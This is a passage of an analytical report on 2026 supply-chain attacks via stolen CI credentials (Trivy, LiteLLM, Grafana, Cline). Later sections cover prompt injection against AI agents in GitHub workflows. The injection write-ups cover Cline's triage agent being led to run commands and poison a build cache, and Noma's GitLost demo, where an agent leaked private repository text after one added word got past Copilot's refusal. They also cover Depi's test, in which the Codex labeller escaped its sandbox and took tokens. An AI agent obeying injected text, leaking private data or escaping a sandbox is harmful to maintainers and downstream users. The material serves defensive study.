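The credential stolen from TanStack's release run was short-lived, so the attacker had to use it almost at once. A thief can use a long-lived token for weeks or months, and it often works in more than one repository. A job's repository token works only in its own repository, so an organisation that wants one bot to update several projects may give the bot a personal access token and store it as a secret. Any workflow that can read the secret can then use the bot's authority over all of those projects, and a flaw in just one of these workflows can expose the token.

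### The token taken from Trivy's workflow

Aqua Security, which owns the Trivy scanner, used a service account called aqua-bot for releases and routine updates. In *20 Days Later*, an investigation for BoostSecurity, Proulx (2026) counts at least 33 workflows that used the account's token. He infers from the secret's name and the attacker's later actions that the token could write to repositories across Aqua's GitHub organisation.

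On 27 February 2026, an outsider used a pull request to run code in one of Trivy's privileged workflows and steal the token for its aqua-bot service account. The next day, aqua-bot created branches with the same emoji name that the hackerbot-claw account used in its pull requests. Proulx takes this as a clear sign that the attacker behind hackerbot-claw was testing the token. GitHub accepted the new branches because the token was valid and aqua-bot had permission to create them.

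Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, issuing new ones and cancelling the old. On 19 March the attacker returned, again acting as aqua-bot.

### How access survived the rotation

The Trivy project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says that replacing the credentials took a few days and that Aqua did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. It says only that a thief with one working token "could have" used it to read the new secrets as Aqua put them in place. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) states that the attacker did keep access through credentials that were still valid. Neither account names the credential that remained valid.

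The first version of BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) suggested a simpler explanation, that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token. Khan, the researcher who had studied Dependabot's approval flaw, found evidence against this. A scheduled job that relied on the token failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then started working again, as you would expect if someone had cancelled the token and later stored a new one. Proulx corrected the article and now describes how the attacker regained access as an "open question".

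The correction is compatible with Aqua's explanation, because if Aqua replaced aqua-bot's token while another stolen credential still worked, the attacker could have taken the replacement too. But this second theft is an inference. On 20 March, ramimac (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the attacker had used a personal token, an app's credential or a deploy key (which gives access to one repository).

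It is also unclear whether the same people were responsible in both months. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes the compromises of Trivy and several other tools to a criminal group of that name. Proulx describes one attacker returning, while SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that hackerbot-claw stole the token and TeamPCP later used the access that remained.

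### The release and the rewritten tags of 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker added a release tag, v0.69.4, to Trivy's repository. The release pipeline treated the tag like one from a maintainer, as had happened at elementary-data. It logged in to three registries with Aqua's credentials and published a malicious version of the scanner. The registries accepted this version because the logins were valid, and it was available for about three hours from 18:22.

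The malicious code was never on Trivy's main branch, because the build fetched it from another server. Homebrew compiles Trivy from the project's source, so its users got a clean program even though Homebrew had automatically adopted the new version number. Under SLSA, independent rebuilders are expected to provide this protection. BoostSecurity first reported that Homebrew's copies were malicious, but corrected this too.

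The attacker also rewrote version tags in the repositories for trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, and setup-trivy, which installs it. Aqua counts 76 of 77 tags rewritten in trivy-action and all seven in setup-trivy. Proulx puts the trivy-action figure at 75 of 76 and reports that more than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action. The malicious tags stayed in place for about 12 hours in trivy-action and four in setup-trivy.

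On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious versions to the Docker Hub registry without going through GitHub. According to the advisory, the attacker had compromised the credentials for Docker Hub separately. The 19 March release job held a Docker Hub login, so it is a plausible source, but the advisory does not make that connection. The same evening, someone made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the company's second attempt at containment.

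### Why a movable tag passes on trust

A version tag is a name that points to a commit, and anyone with write access to the repository can normally move it to another commit. A workflow that requests trivy-action by tag runs whatever code the tag points to at that moment. Even if the workflow's author reviewed the original code, whoever controls the tag can later point it to different code, which will have access to the job's secrets.

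An attacker who takes over a repository cannot put new code under an old commit identifier, so a workflow that uses the identifier gets the same code each time. If the workflow uses a tag instead, anyone who can write to the repository, including someone with a stolen token, can change the code it gets.

Users had little reason to suspect a change, because the version number in their workflow files stayed the same. The malicious code also ran before the normal scan, which then produced the expected results.

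Proulx points out that a similar attack happened almost exactly a year earlier. In March 2025, attackers pointed the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, another popular GitHub Actions component, to code that wrote workflows' secrets into the workflow logs.

GitHub's immutable releases setting is meant to lock a release and its tag. The advisory credits this setting with saving 0.35.0, the only trivy-action tag that the attacker left alone. Aqua's own post gives that explanation and an alternative, that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker based the malicious versions, so replacing it might have drawn attention. The case is weak evidence that the setting works. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the rewritten tags, possibly because the attacker locked them after changing them.

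Pinning code to a fixed identifier can fail as well. Workflows that pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 got a safe copy of it, but that copy referred to setup-trivy by a movable tag. If they ran during the four hours when setup-trivy was compromised, they could still run the malicious code. Pinning also doesn't guarantee that the code was safe to begin with. The attacker changed Trivy's release workflow to pin a component to an exact commit, which looked like good practice, but the commit was malicious.

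Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because GitHub's "verified creator" mark identifies the organisation behind a component but doesn't show whether someone else is using that organisation's bot account. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, the foundation had allowed its projects to use components from verified creators. It suspended all of these components while it investigated.

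### From the scanner to other organisations

A security scanner has to read a project's code, so it often runs in the project's build pipeline. If the job that runs the scanner holds publishing credentials, the scanner can use them, even though it doesn't need to publish software. A compromised scanner can therefore collect credentials from thousands of organisations that never gave its makers any authority over their releases.

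LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to call many AI models, had a job that ran Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found more than 230 secrets within reach of that job, including LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the uploads bypassed the project's official release workflow. PyPI accepted them because the publishing credentials were valid.

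The evidence that the attacker got this credential through Trivy is less direct. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say their "present understanding" is that a compromised Trivy package ran during the scan and exposed the credentials. They blame the pipeline for running its steps in one shared environment, using long-lived publishing credentials, and not pinning Trivy to a specific version. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* states as fact that the attacker got the credential this way.

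BoostSecurity found evidence against this explanation in the job's logs. Every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action either. BoostSecurity suggests that another job or a developer's computer may have run a malicious copy from a different source, and calls the connection to Trivy a working hypothesis. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the token exposure to Trivy, both for LiteLLM and for Telnyx, another Python package that attackers compromised. Trivy remains the most likely source, but the step at which LiteLLM's token leaked is unconfirmed.

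The sources also disagree on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and received its first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after LiteLLM's 40 minutes. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times while they were available.

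The campaign also reached Checkmarx and the European Commission. *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026) traces the compromise of Checkmarx, which makes the KICS scanner, to service-account credentials it lost by running Trivy. Other organisations run KICS in their own pipelines, so the attacker could repeat the theft there. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026) reports that the campaign resumed after a 26-day pause with three more compromises, of KICS again, Bitwarden's command-line tool and the xinference package.

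On 19 March, the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has "high confidence" that the key leaked through Trivy, because the dates match, the attacker sought the kind of credential that the malicious code collected, and the Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through normal updates. The key had management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker entered them. The stolen data came from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

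| Step | Credential | Why the next system accepted it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's workflow to Aqua's repositories, February | aqua-bot's personal access token | The account could write to them | Confirmed |
| February's access to the return on 19 March | Unknown | aqua-bot still had its rights | Inferred |
| Release tag to the registries | Aqua's registry logins | The release job used valid logins | Confirmed |
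| Rewritten tags to users' pipelines | None needed | Workflows requested the code by tag | Confirmed |
| Trivy to LiteLLM's packages | PyPI publishing credential | The credential was valid | Upload confirmed; theft through Trivy inferred |
| Trivy to the European Commission | Amazon cloud key | The key was valid | High confidence, according to CERT-EU |

### Counting the victims

Published totals measure different things. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites a count by the security company Mandiant of more than 1,000 compromised environments in online business software. In August, after researchers had analysed a large collection of stolen files, *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (CloudSEK, 2026) reported more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations, with about 434,000 pipelines. CloudSEK warns that potential exposure is not the same as confirmed compromise.

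CloudSEK's figure for pipelines is probably too high. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files. Only 118,829 of these were captures from build machines, and Hudson Rock linked them to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK's figure is so close to the total number of files that its "pipelines" are probably files, which is how SOCRadar describes them.

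Most of this exposure began before the LiteLLM compromise, to which headlines attributed it. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them appeared in the collection before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18:05 on 19 March, after the attacker had rewritten the tags but 17 minutes before the malicious Trivy release became available. The first victims were therefore probably running the rewritten tags. Few victims have come forward. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists the AI company Mercor as the first confirmed disclosure, around the start of April.

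### The credential that Grafana missed

Grafana Labs had a similar experience in May, after its build machines ran one of the malicious TanStack packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the malicious code first ran at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, less than a minute after the packages started to appear on npm. The company rotated the credentials it believed the code had exposed, but missed one.

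At 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the theft, someone used an automated account called grafana-delivery-bot to make a malicious commit. GitHub accepted the commit because the account still had its rights. About six hours later, the attacker began copying Grafana's repositories and eventually took all of them. Grafana's security team learned of this on 16 May from an extortion demand, which the company refused to pay.

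In the review's timeline, one group stole the credential and another demanded money. The FBI advises TeamPCP's victims to treat stolen credentials as a lasting risk, partly because the credentials can pass to other groups.

Grafana states that the attacker downloaded its code without altering it, but the timeline includes malicious commits and changes that staff had to reverse. Mandiant, which audited the incident, says only that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply its users.

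### Which link each defence would have cut

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage from the February theft at Trivy. If aqua-bot's token had worked only in Trivy's own repository, the attacker could still have published a malicious release, but could not have rewritten the tags in trivy-action and setup-trivy. If LiteLLM's scanning job had not had access to publishing credentials, a malicious scanner could not have used them to publish anything. LiteLLM has since begun separating its tests, scans and releases.

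Short-lived tokens offer the most protection when a thief waits before using them. Five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the LiteLLM uploads, and 60 hours between the theft and the first malicious commit at Grafana, so a credential that expired within an hour would probably have been useless to the attacker in both cases. LiteLLM and Telnyx have moved to trusted publishing, which uses short-lived tokens. But BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can steal a short-lived token while it is still valid, as happened at TanStack. An attacker can also use a short-lived credential to create a lasting one if its permissions allow. At the European Commission, the attacker used the stolen key to create a new key for an existing user, so the expiry of the stolen key alone would not have ended the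 access.

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions protects a compromised project's users, but not the project itself. It would have kept most workflows from running the rewritten Trivy tags, and it did protect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pins its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Waiting before installing new releases offers similar protection, because the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM were all gone within a day. PyPI gives three days as an example and the FBI suggests seven. Both methods can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a check for known vulnerabilities.

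If Aqua's explanation is right, cancelling every exposed credential simultaneously would have kept the February incident from leading to the March one. It would not have helped Grafana in its first clean-up, because staff had overlooked a credential and so could not cancel it. In its second clean-up, Grafana suspended all of its GitHub apps within four hours of confirming the breach, without first working out which ones the attacker had used. It then restored normal work one repository at a time, after reviewing each and moving it to a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

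This approach is disruptive. Grafana froze non-critical code changes for more than a week, and even replacing one token at Aqua seems to have stopped a scheduled job for over a day. A signing key is even harder to replace, because users' machines have to be set up to trust the new one. Proulx reported that Trivy's release job had exposed a key used since 2019 to sign Linux packages, and that Aqua had not yet replaced it.

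## AI agents that read strangers' text inside build pipelines

The outsider who stole aqua-bot's token had to get one of Trivy's workflows to run code from a pull request. Some projects run an AI agent in GitHub Actions to sort or answer new issues. An outsider can try to misdirect such an agent by writing plain English in an issue, without submitting any code.

### The triage model as a deputy

Triage means reading each new issue, deciding what it is about, and labelling or answering it. An AI agent that does this runs as one step of a workflow, so it can use whatever the job makes available, which may include the repository token, other secrets, and the machine's files and network connection. The stranger who wrote the issue has none of this access. The agent is therefore a deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, and it becomes a confused deputy if the stranger's text leads it to use the workflow's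 access for the stranger's purposes.

A triage agent receives the maintainers' task description and the stranger's issue in a single stream of text, whereas the compiler kept its instructions separate from the customer's source code and file name. Maintainers can mark where the stranger's words begin and tell the model not to obey them, but the marks and the warning are also text that the model has to interpret. Whether it follows them depends on its training and on how the stranger words the issue.

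Script injection begins in much the same way, when GitHub replaces a placeholder in a shell script with a stranger's text. Maintainers can reliably prevent it by putting the text in an environment variable, and a reviewer can confirm from the workflow file that the script handles the variable properly. The triage workflow at Cline, the AI coding tool, used the same kind of placeholder to paste each issue's title into the model's prompt. An environment variable would not have helped, because the model had to read the title to triage the issue.

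InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a commenter who considers prompt injection unavoidable because users intend their input as an instruction. Chatbot users do intend this, but it is less true of maintainers who use a triage agent. They want the agent to find out what an issue is about, and few want it to do whatever the issue asks. However, the software cannot enforce that intention inside the model.

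Software outside the model can still enforce precise rules about which accounts can start the agent, which tools the agent may use, and what the job can read or save. These limits account for most of the differences between the cases at Cline, GitHub and OpenAI.

### Cline's issue triager

Programmers install Cline as an extension to their editor or as a command-line program, and the company behind it had announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue. They also turned off the usual requirement that the person opening the issue have write access, so any GitHub user could start the agent.

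The maintainers gave the agent tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, few of which triage requires. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, giving shell access to a model that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The workflow's repository token could read the project's files and write to issues, but could not change code. The only other secret the workflow held directly was the key that paid for its use of Claude. A reviewer who looked only at these credentials might have expected nothing worse than a false comment or a large bill.

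Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the greater danger came from the build cache. The triage job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the triage job could replace files that the nightly workflow would later restore and run. TanStack's attacker used the same kind of shared cache a few months later. GitHub's read-only rule for caches, in force since June 2026, would stop a job like Cline's from saving the replacement files.

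The nightly workflow held publishing tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline published its main releases through a separate workflow that did not use the cache, but the nightly tokens could publish those releases too. Both stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary versions of its command-line program.

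| Actor | Rights it held | Check that was missing or too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Open an issue | None needed, since anyone may do this |
| Triage agent | Run commands; read the project; write to issues; save to the shared cache | The workflow accepted every GitHub user and put no limit on the commands |
| Nightly release job | Publish to npm and two extension stores | The job did not check who had saved the files it restored |
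| npm and the stores | Distribute new versions | A valid token for test versions also worked for main releases |

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. Claude ran his code in every attempt. He inferred the remaining steps from how the workflows shared their cache and tokens.

He reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He then contacted a Cline developer, the company's chief executive and its security address, but got no answer about the flaw. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The workflow had been in place for 50 days.

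### The token that Cline failed to cancel

Cline correctly replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens because it did not show the one they had missed.

On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the warning to Cline, which replied the next day that it had cancelled every earlier token.

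At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package's settings had changed so that installing it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and cancelled the right token.

In its first reply to Khan, Cline had written that its exposure was reduced because production releases required a maintainer's approval. But that approval was part of Cline's own release process and npm did not require it, so anyone who held the token could publish without it, much as the attacker at LiteLLM did.

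Cline stresses that nobody received malicious code, and the official advisory, which OSV reproduces, also describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. But the publisher could have put any code in the package with the same token, which still worked more than a week after Cline believed it had closed the route.

Cline has since moved to trusted publishing, so it no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. It also requires staff to test that an old credential has stopped working, instead of relying on a management page. Cline's staff, unlike Grafana's, knew which credential to cancel, and this test would have revealed their mistake.

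### How the publishing token was stolen

The vulnerable workflow, the failed cancellation and the unauthorised release are well established, but the theft of the token is less well documented.

Khan found that several nightly release runs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched a trace left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had released to demonstrate the technique. They are good evidence that someone had tampered with the cache before his disclosure, but he writes that it is "unclear" whether they entered through the triage workflow, which he considers the most obvious path.

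The anonymous message adds some support, because its author claimed that the npm credential still worked and was right, although Cline denied it. Someone without the token could have guessed this, but the simplest explanation is that the author had it by 10 February. Khan says the person who published version 2.3.0 was "presumably" the one who had exploited the flaw.

Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used an issue to obtain the publishing token, and reports that a third party used the token. It does not identify an issue that contained an injected instruction or a run that leaked the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* appropriately says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the triage workflow. The attack most likely began with prompt injection, but this is an inference.

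### GitLost: a public reply with private contents

Cline's agent was dangerous because a later job trusted its files. In July 2026, Noma Security demonstrated an attack that needed no later job. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that lets a team write an agent's task in ordinary language and run it through GitHub Actions. The agent uses either Claude or GitHub Copilot.

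Noma's workflow started when an issue was assigned, which normally means making someone responsible for it. The agent could read the issue, read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and reply in a public comment.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent followed instructions in the issue, fetched introductory files from other repositories and posted them in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), one file came from a private repository and one from a public one. A third repository had no such file.

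| Actor | Rights it held | Check that was missing or too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Open an issue; read public comments | None needed |
| Assigning automation | Assign issues | Assignment did not depend on who had written the issue |
| Agent | Read private repositories; comment in public | Nothing outside the model stopped private text from going into a public reply |

This is the third-party variant of the confused deputy. The organisation had the right to read and publish its own private files, and the agent was working for it, so a check of either party's permissions would have allowed both actions. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* likewise notes that the agent did nothing outside its authorisation. A useful check would have detected that a stranger's text had led the agent to move private text into a public place.

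GitHub had protections inside the model to prevent this. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the instruction when the researchers gave it alone, but complied after they added one word that made it look like part of the existing task. The request and its consequences were the same each time, so a rule about where private text may go would have blocked both versions.

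### The conditions for GitLost and GitHub's response

Noma attacked its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data. The attack needed an agent that could read private repositories and comment in public, so Levi is too broad in writing that an attacker only had to open an issue at an organisation that used Agentic Workflows and wait. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent can read other repositories only if the organisation configures a personal access token for that purpose, so the organisation itself has to grant the access that the attack misuses.

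Some organisations have good reason to give an agent broad access, because answering a question about one program may require consulting the code of another. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, argues that broad access persists because granting it once is less work than choosing the right access for each task. This explanation is plausible, even though it suits the company's business.

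By default, GitHub also limits who can start these agents to users with write access or higher, according to its *Security Best Practices*, which advises care before opening them to everyone in a public repository. This protects against a stranger starting an agent directly. It may offer less protection when an automation assigns a stranger's issue to an agent, because the automation starts the agent but the stranger wrote the text it reads.

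Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that Noma published with GitHub's knowledge. Accounts of what GitHub did next are incomplete. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. It also reported that GitHub had not added a warning about sharing keys between repositories, which Noma had proposed for GitHub's documentation. Kiteworks later wrote that GitHub had updated the documentation, but did not quote or describe the change. Kiteworks added that Noma still considered the underlying design flaw unfixed.

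In November, GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes agents that have read-only access by default, with separate jobs for writing. Expert Insights had already described separate writing jobs as part of GitHub's guidance in July, so this was not a new defence against GitLost. InfoQ also notes that the protections do not cover workflows that give an agent direct write permission or use custom jobs. A separate writing job can still leak private text in a public comment if it accepts whatever the agent submits.

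### The Codex issue labeller

The public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Codex to suggest labels for new issues. In November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, published a possible route from this labeller to the official Codex package on npm. They write in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) that this route let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline". Their evidence is stronger for the early steps of the route than for the later ones.

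The workflow put the issue's title and text directly into the agent's prompt and allowed any GitHub user to start it. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, separates what Depi demonstrated from what would have had to follow:

| Step | Greater right the attacker would gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | Run commands in the agent's sandbox | Shown in Depi's test environment |
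| Agent to the surrounding job | Use the job's repository token and an internal token | Shown in the test environment, with a different sandbox setting |
| Labelling job to build job | Run code in a more privileged build, through the shared cache | Depends on what the labelling job may save |
| Build job to release workflow | Request a credential to publish on npm | Not carried through to a malicious release |

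A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. OpenAI had kept the job's tokens out of the agent's own environment, but another program on the same machine held them, so their safety depended on the sandbox. In Depi's test, the agent escaped the sandbox and obtained the tokens.

OpenAI's published workflow used a sandbox setting that let the agent read files but not change them. Depi tested its escape with a setting that also let the agent change the working files. Antipov concludes that the whole route is still only partly proved for the original configuration. GitHub's June rule on caches adds to the doubt.

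The last step would have used trusted publishing. A maintainer's later action on a release would have started the workflow that could request the credential. As at TanStack, npm could have confirmed the workflow's identity without detecting that an outsider had influenced it.

Depi reported the flaw to OpenAI through a reward programme, and OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish. OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It initially paid $1,000 and has yet to make a final assessment. Antipov found no sign that anyone had infected the official package, and Codex users did not have to install a fix.

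### The three agents compared

| | Cline | GitLost | Codex labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trigger the agent | Anyone who opened an issue | An automation that assigned a stranger's issue | Anyone who opened an issue |
| What it could read | Issues, the project's files and web pages | The issue, and the organisation's public and private repositories | Issues; also the job's tokens, in Depi's test |
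| What it could write | Issues, files on its machine and the shared cache | A public comment | Suggested labels; possibly the cache, after a sandbox escape |
| Later job that trusted its output | Nightly release | None | A build job, then the release workflow |
| Known result | Unauthorised npm release, with the agent's part inferred | Leak in a demonstration | Commands and stolen tokens in a test environment |

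All three agents took text from people with no rights in the project, but they needed different defences. Preventing outsiders' jobs from writing to the cache would have blocked the proposed attack routes at Cline and OpenAI, but not the GitLost leak, which was complete as soon as the comment appeared. Removing access to private repositories would have prevented that leak, but Cline's agent could do harm without that access.

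The agents' assigned tasks also revealed little about their authority. The Codex agent had the smallest task, choosing labels, but what it could affect depended on the sandbox, the other programs running on its machine, and what later jobs would accept from it.

### Resistance rates and repeated attempts

The tests at Cline and Noma do not establish a resistance rate, which is the share of injection attempts that a model refuses in a particular test. Khan's injection worked every time, but he tested only one attack on one model, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 dated November 2025. Copilot refused Noma's instruction in one form and followed it in another. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, an AI code reviewer refused the planted instructions. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that succeed, so counting published successes would exaggerate how often models fail.

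Even an accurate rate would need careful reading. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The success rates in this table are hypothetical:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

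Five hundred attempts is realistic, since the prt-scan campaign opened more pull requests than that. A model that resists 99% of attempts would probably be a safe assistant for someone who rarely receives hostile text, but it would be a weak barrier in a public repository, where anyone can open an issue and retry after a failure with almost no effort.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Sending the same text repeatedly may fail every time because the model refuses it for the same reason. An attacker who changes the wording after each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, as Noma did by adding a word. Maintainers can reduce the number of attempts by blocking suspicious accounts or limiting how often the agent runs, but these measures help only against attempts they can see. Khan and Depi both tested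 away from the projects' live systems, and a criminal could do the same.

A higher resistance rate still helps because it stops careless attackers and gives maintainers more time to notice persistent ones. But the acceptable failure rate depends on what happens when the model fails. One mistake in a hundred may be tolerable if the result is a wrong label but intolerable if it is a release to millions of users.

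### Limits on the agent's tools and output

Cline removed its triage agent and has said that any replacement will be read-only, with no shell access. Khan had proposed a less drastic fix, in which the agent could still read files and make a few necessary requests to GitHub. He also advised Cline to stop using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, which would have prevented a hijacked triage agent from reaching the publishing tokens through the cache. He further recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, so that a token stolen from the nightly workflow in some other way could not be used to publish a main release.

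Read-only access can still expose secrets. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub component for Claude Code removed sensitive values from the environment of shell commands, but did not apply the same protection to the agent's file-reading tool. That tool could read the workflow's Anthropic key and perhaps other credentials. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code 2.1.128. The GitLost agent also leaked private text, using only its permissions to read and reply.

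The narrowest fix for an agent like Noma's is to let it read only public repositories when it handles public issues. Its replies could then repeat only what is already public. To keep answers that draw on private code, the organisation would need a person to read each reply before it appeared, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

OpenAI's new labeller loses less functionality by not running commands, because labelling never required them. A stranger can still get the model to choose the wrong label. If ordinary software accepts only labels from a fixed list, that is all the stranger can do, unless another workflow treats one of those labels as an approval.

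## Agents that direct other agents

Ordinary software can restrict a triage agent to a fixed list of labels, but agents that direct other agents often have no such limit. They exchange tasks and results as free text, and the receiving agent has to infer from that text what the user allowed.

### What a sub-agent receives and returns

An orchestrator can give a sub-agent a task description, tools, credentials, and background from memory, such as the earlier conversation or saved notes. The tools determine which actions the sub-agent can take, and the credentials determine which systems will accept those actions. When the sub-agent finishes, it returns a report, which the orchestrator's model reads before choosing the next step.

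A limit that exists only in the task text or in memory depends on the model following it. The exchange can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the system should have checked |
|---|---|
| Excess inheritance | Whether the sub-agent's task needs everything it receives |
| A report treated as an instruction | Whether the sub-agent had the right to decide what its report recommends |
| Borrowed rights | Whether an agent that asks another to act, or starts another to act, may take the action itself |
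| Orphaned sub-agents | Whether the agent that assigned the work is still running |

The main coding products pass the parent agent's permissions to its sub-agents. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, though most get a restricted set of tools. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy. Codex also reapplies changes the user makes to the parent's permissions during a session, so if the user loosens the parent's sandbox, sub-agents that start afterwards get the looser one too. When a sub-agent needs a new approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

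Inheriting the parent's rules should keep a sub-agent from doing more than its parent could, but it doesn't limit the sub-agent to what its own task requires. If a parent that is allowed to edit a whole project starts a sub-agent to check one file, the sub-agent may be able to edit the whole project too.

A parent agent's conversation passes to its sub-agents less freely. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, each sub-agent starts a fresh conversation, and only its final message returns to the parent. This keeps hostile text in the parent's conversation away from the sub-agent, unless the parent repeats it in the task. But the parent doesn't see the web pages or files behind the sub-agent's conclusion, so it has little chance of noticing that a stranger's text shaped the conclusion.

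*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) reports tests in which OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, passed on much more to its sub-agents. OpenClaw's software gives a new sub-agent two of the parent's instruction files and adds the parent's login profiles as a fallback. The paper found that in practice the sub-agent also got the parent's chat history and tool settings. By default it could use every tool except four that manage sessions, so it could run shell commands, change files and browse the web.

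Cai and colleagues write the rule that this breaks as

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)),

where b is a sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources that the role needs. OpenClaw gave sub-agents the same default tools whatever their role, so it broke the rule whenever a role needed fewer. Changing the model did not help. The faults also appeared with models from five other companies, because the software around the model decides what a sub-agent inherits.

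If every sub-agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, hostile text in the first agent's memory reaches all of its descendants. Cai and colleagues describe this as the worst case, and it applies to sub-agents that hold long conversations of their own. A sub-agent that starts from a short task description receives the hostile text only if the description includes it. Hermes and Agent Zero, the two other open-source agents in the study, use only this narrower type. The tests began with an agent that an attacker had already compromised, so they show how far a compromise can spread but not how often one begins.

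### How a read-only task becomes a payment

In the invoice example that Surapani and colleagues use to illustrate the confused deputy, a user asks for a summary and the system makes a payment. It is a constructed case, not an incident, but it shows where the limit disappears:

| Handover | What passes | What the receiver lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | A request to summarise invoices in an inbox | Nothing |
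| Inbox to orchestrator | A message that asks for a payment | A reliable sign that the user did not ask for it |
| Orchestrator to finance sub-agent | The payment request | The read-only limit |
| Finance sub-agent to payment service | A payment order with a valid credential | The user's original request, and the message behind the order |

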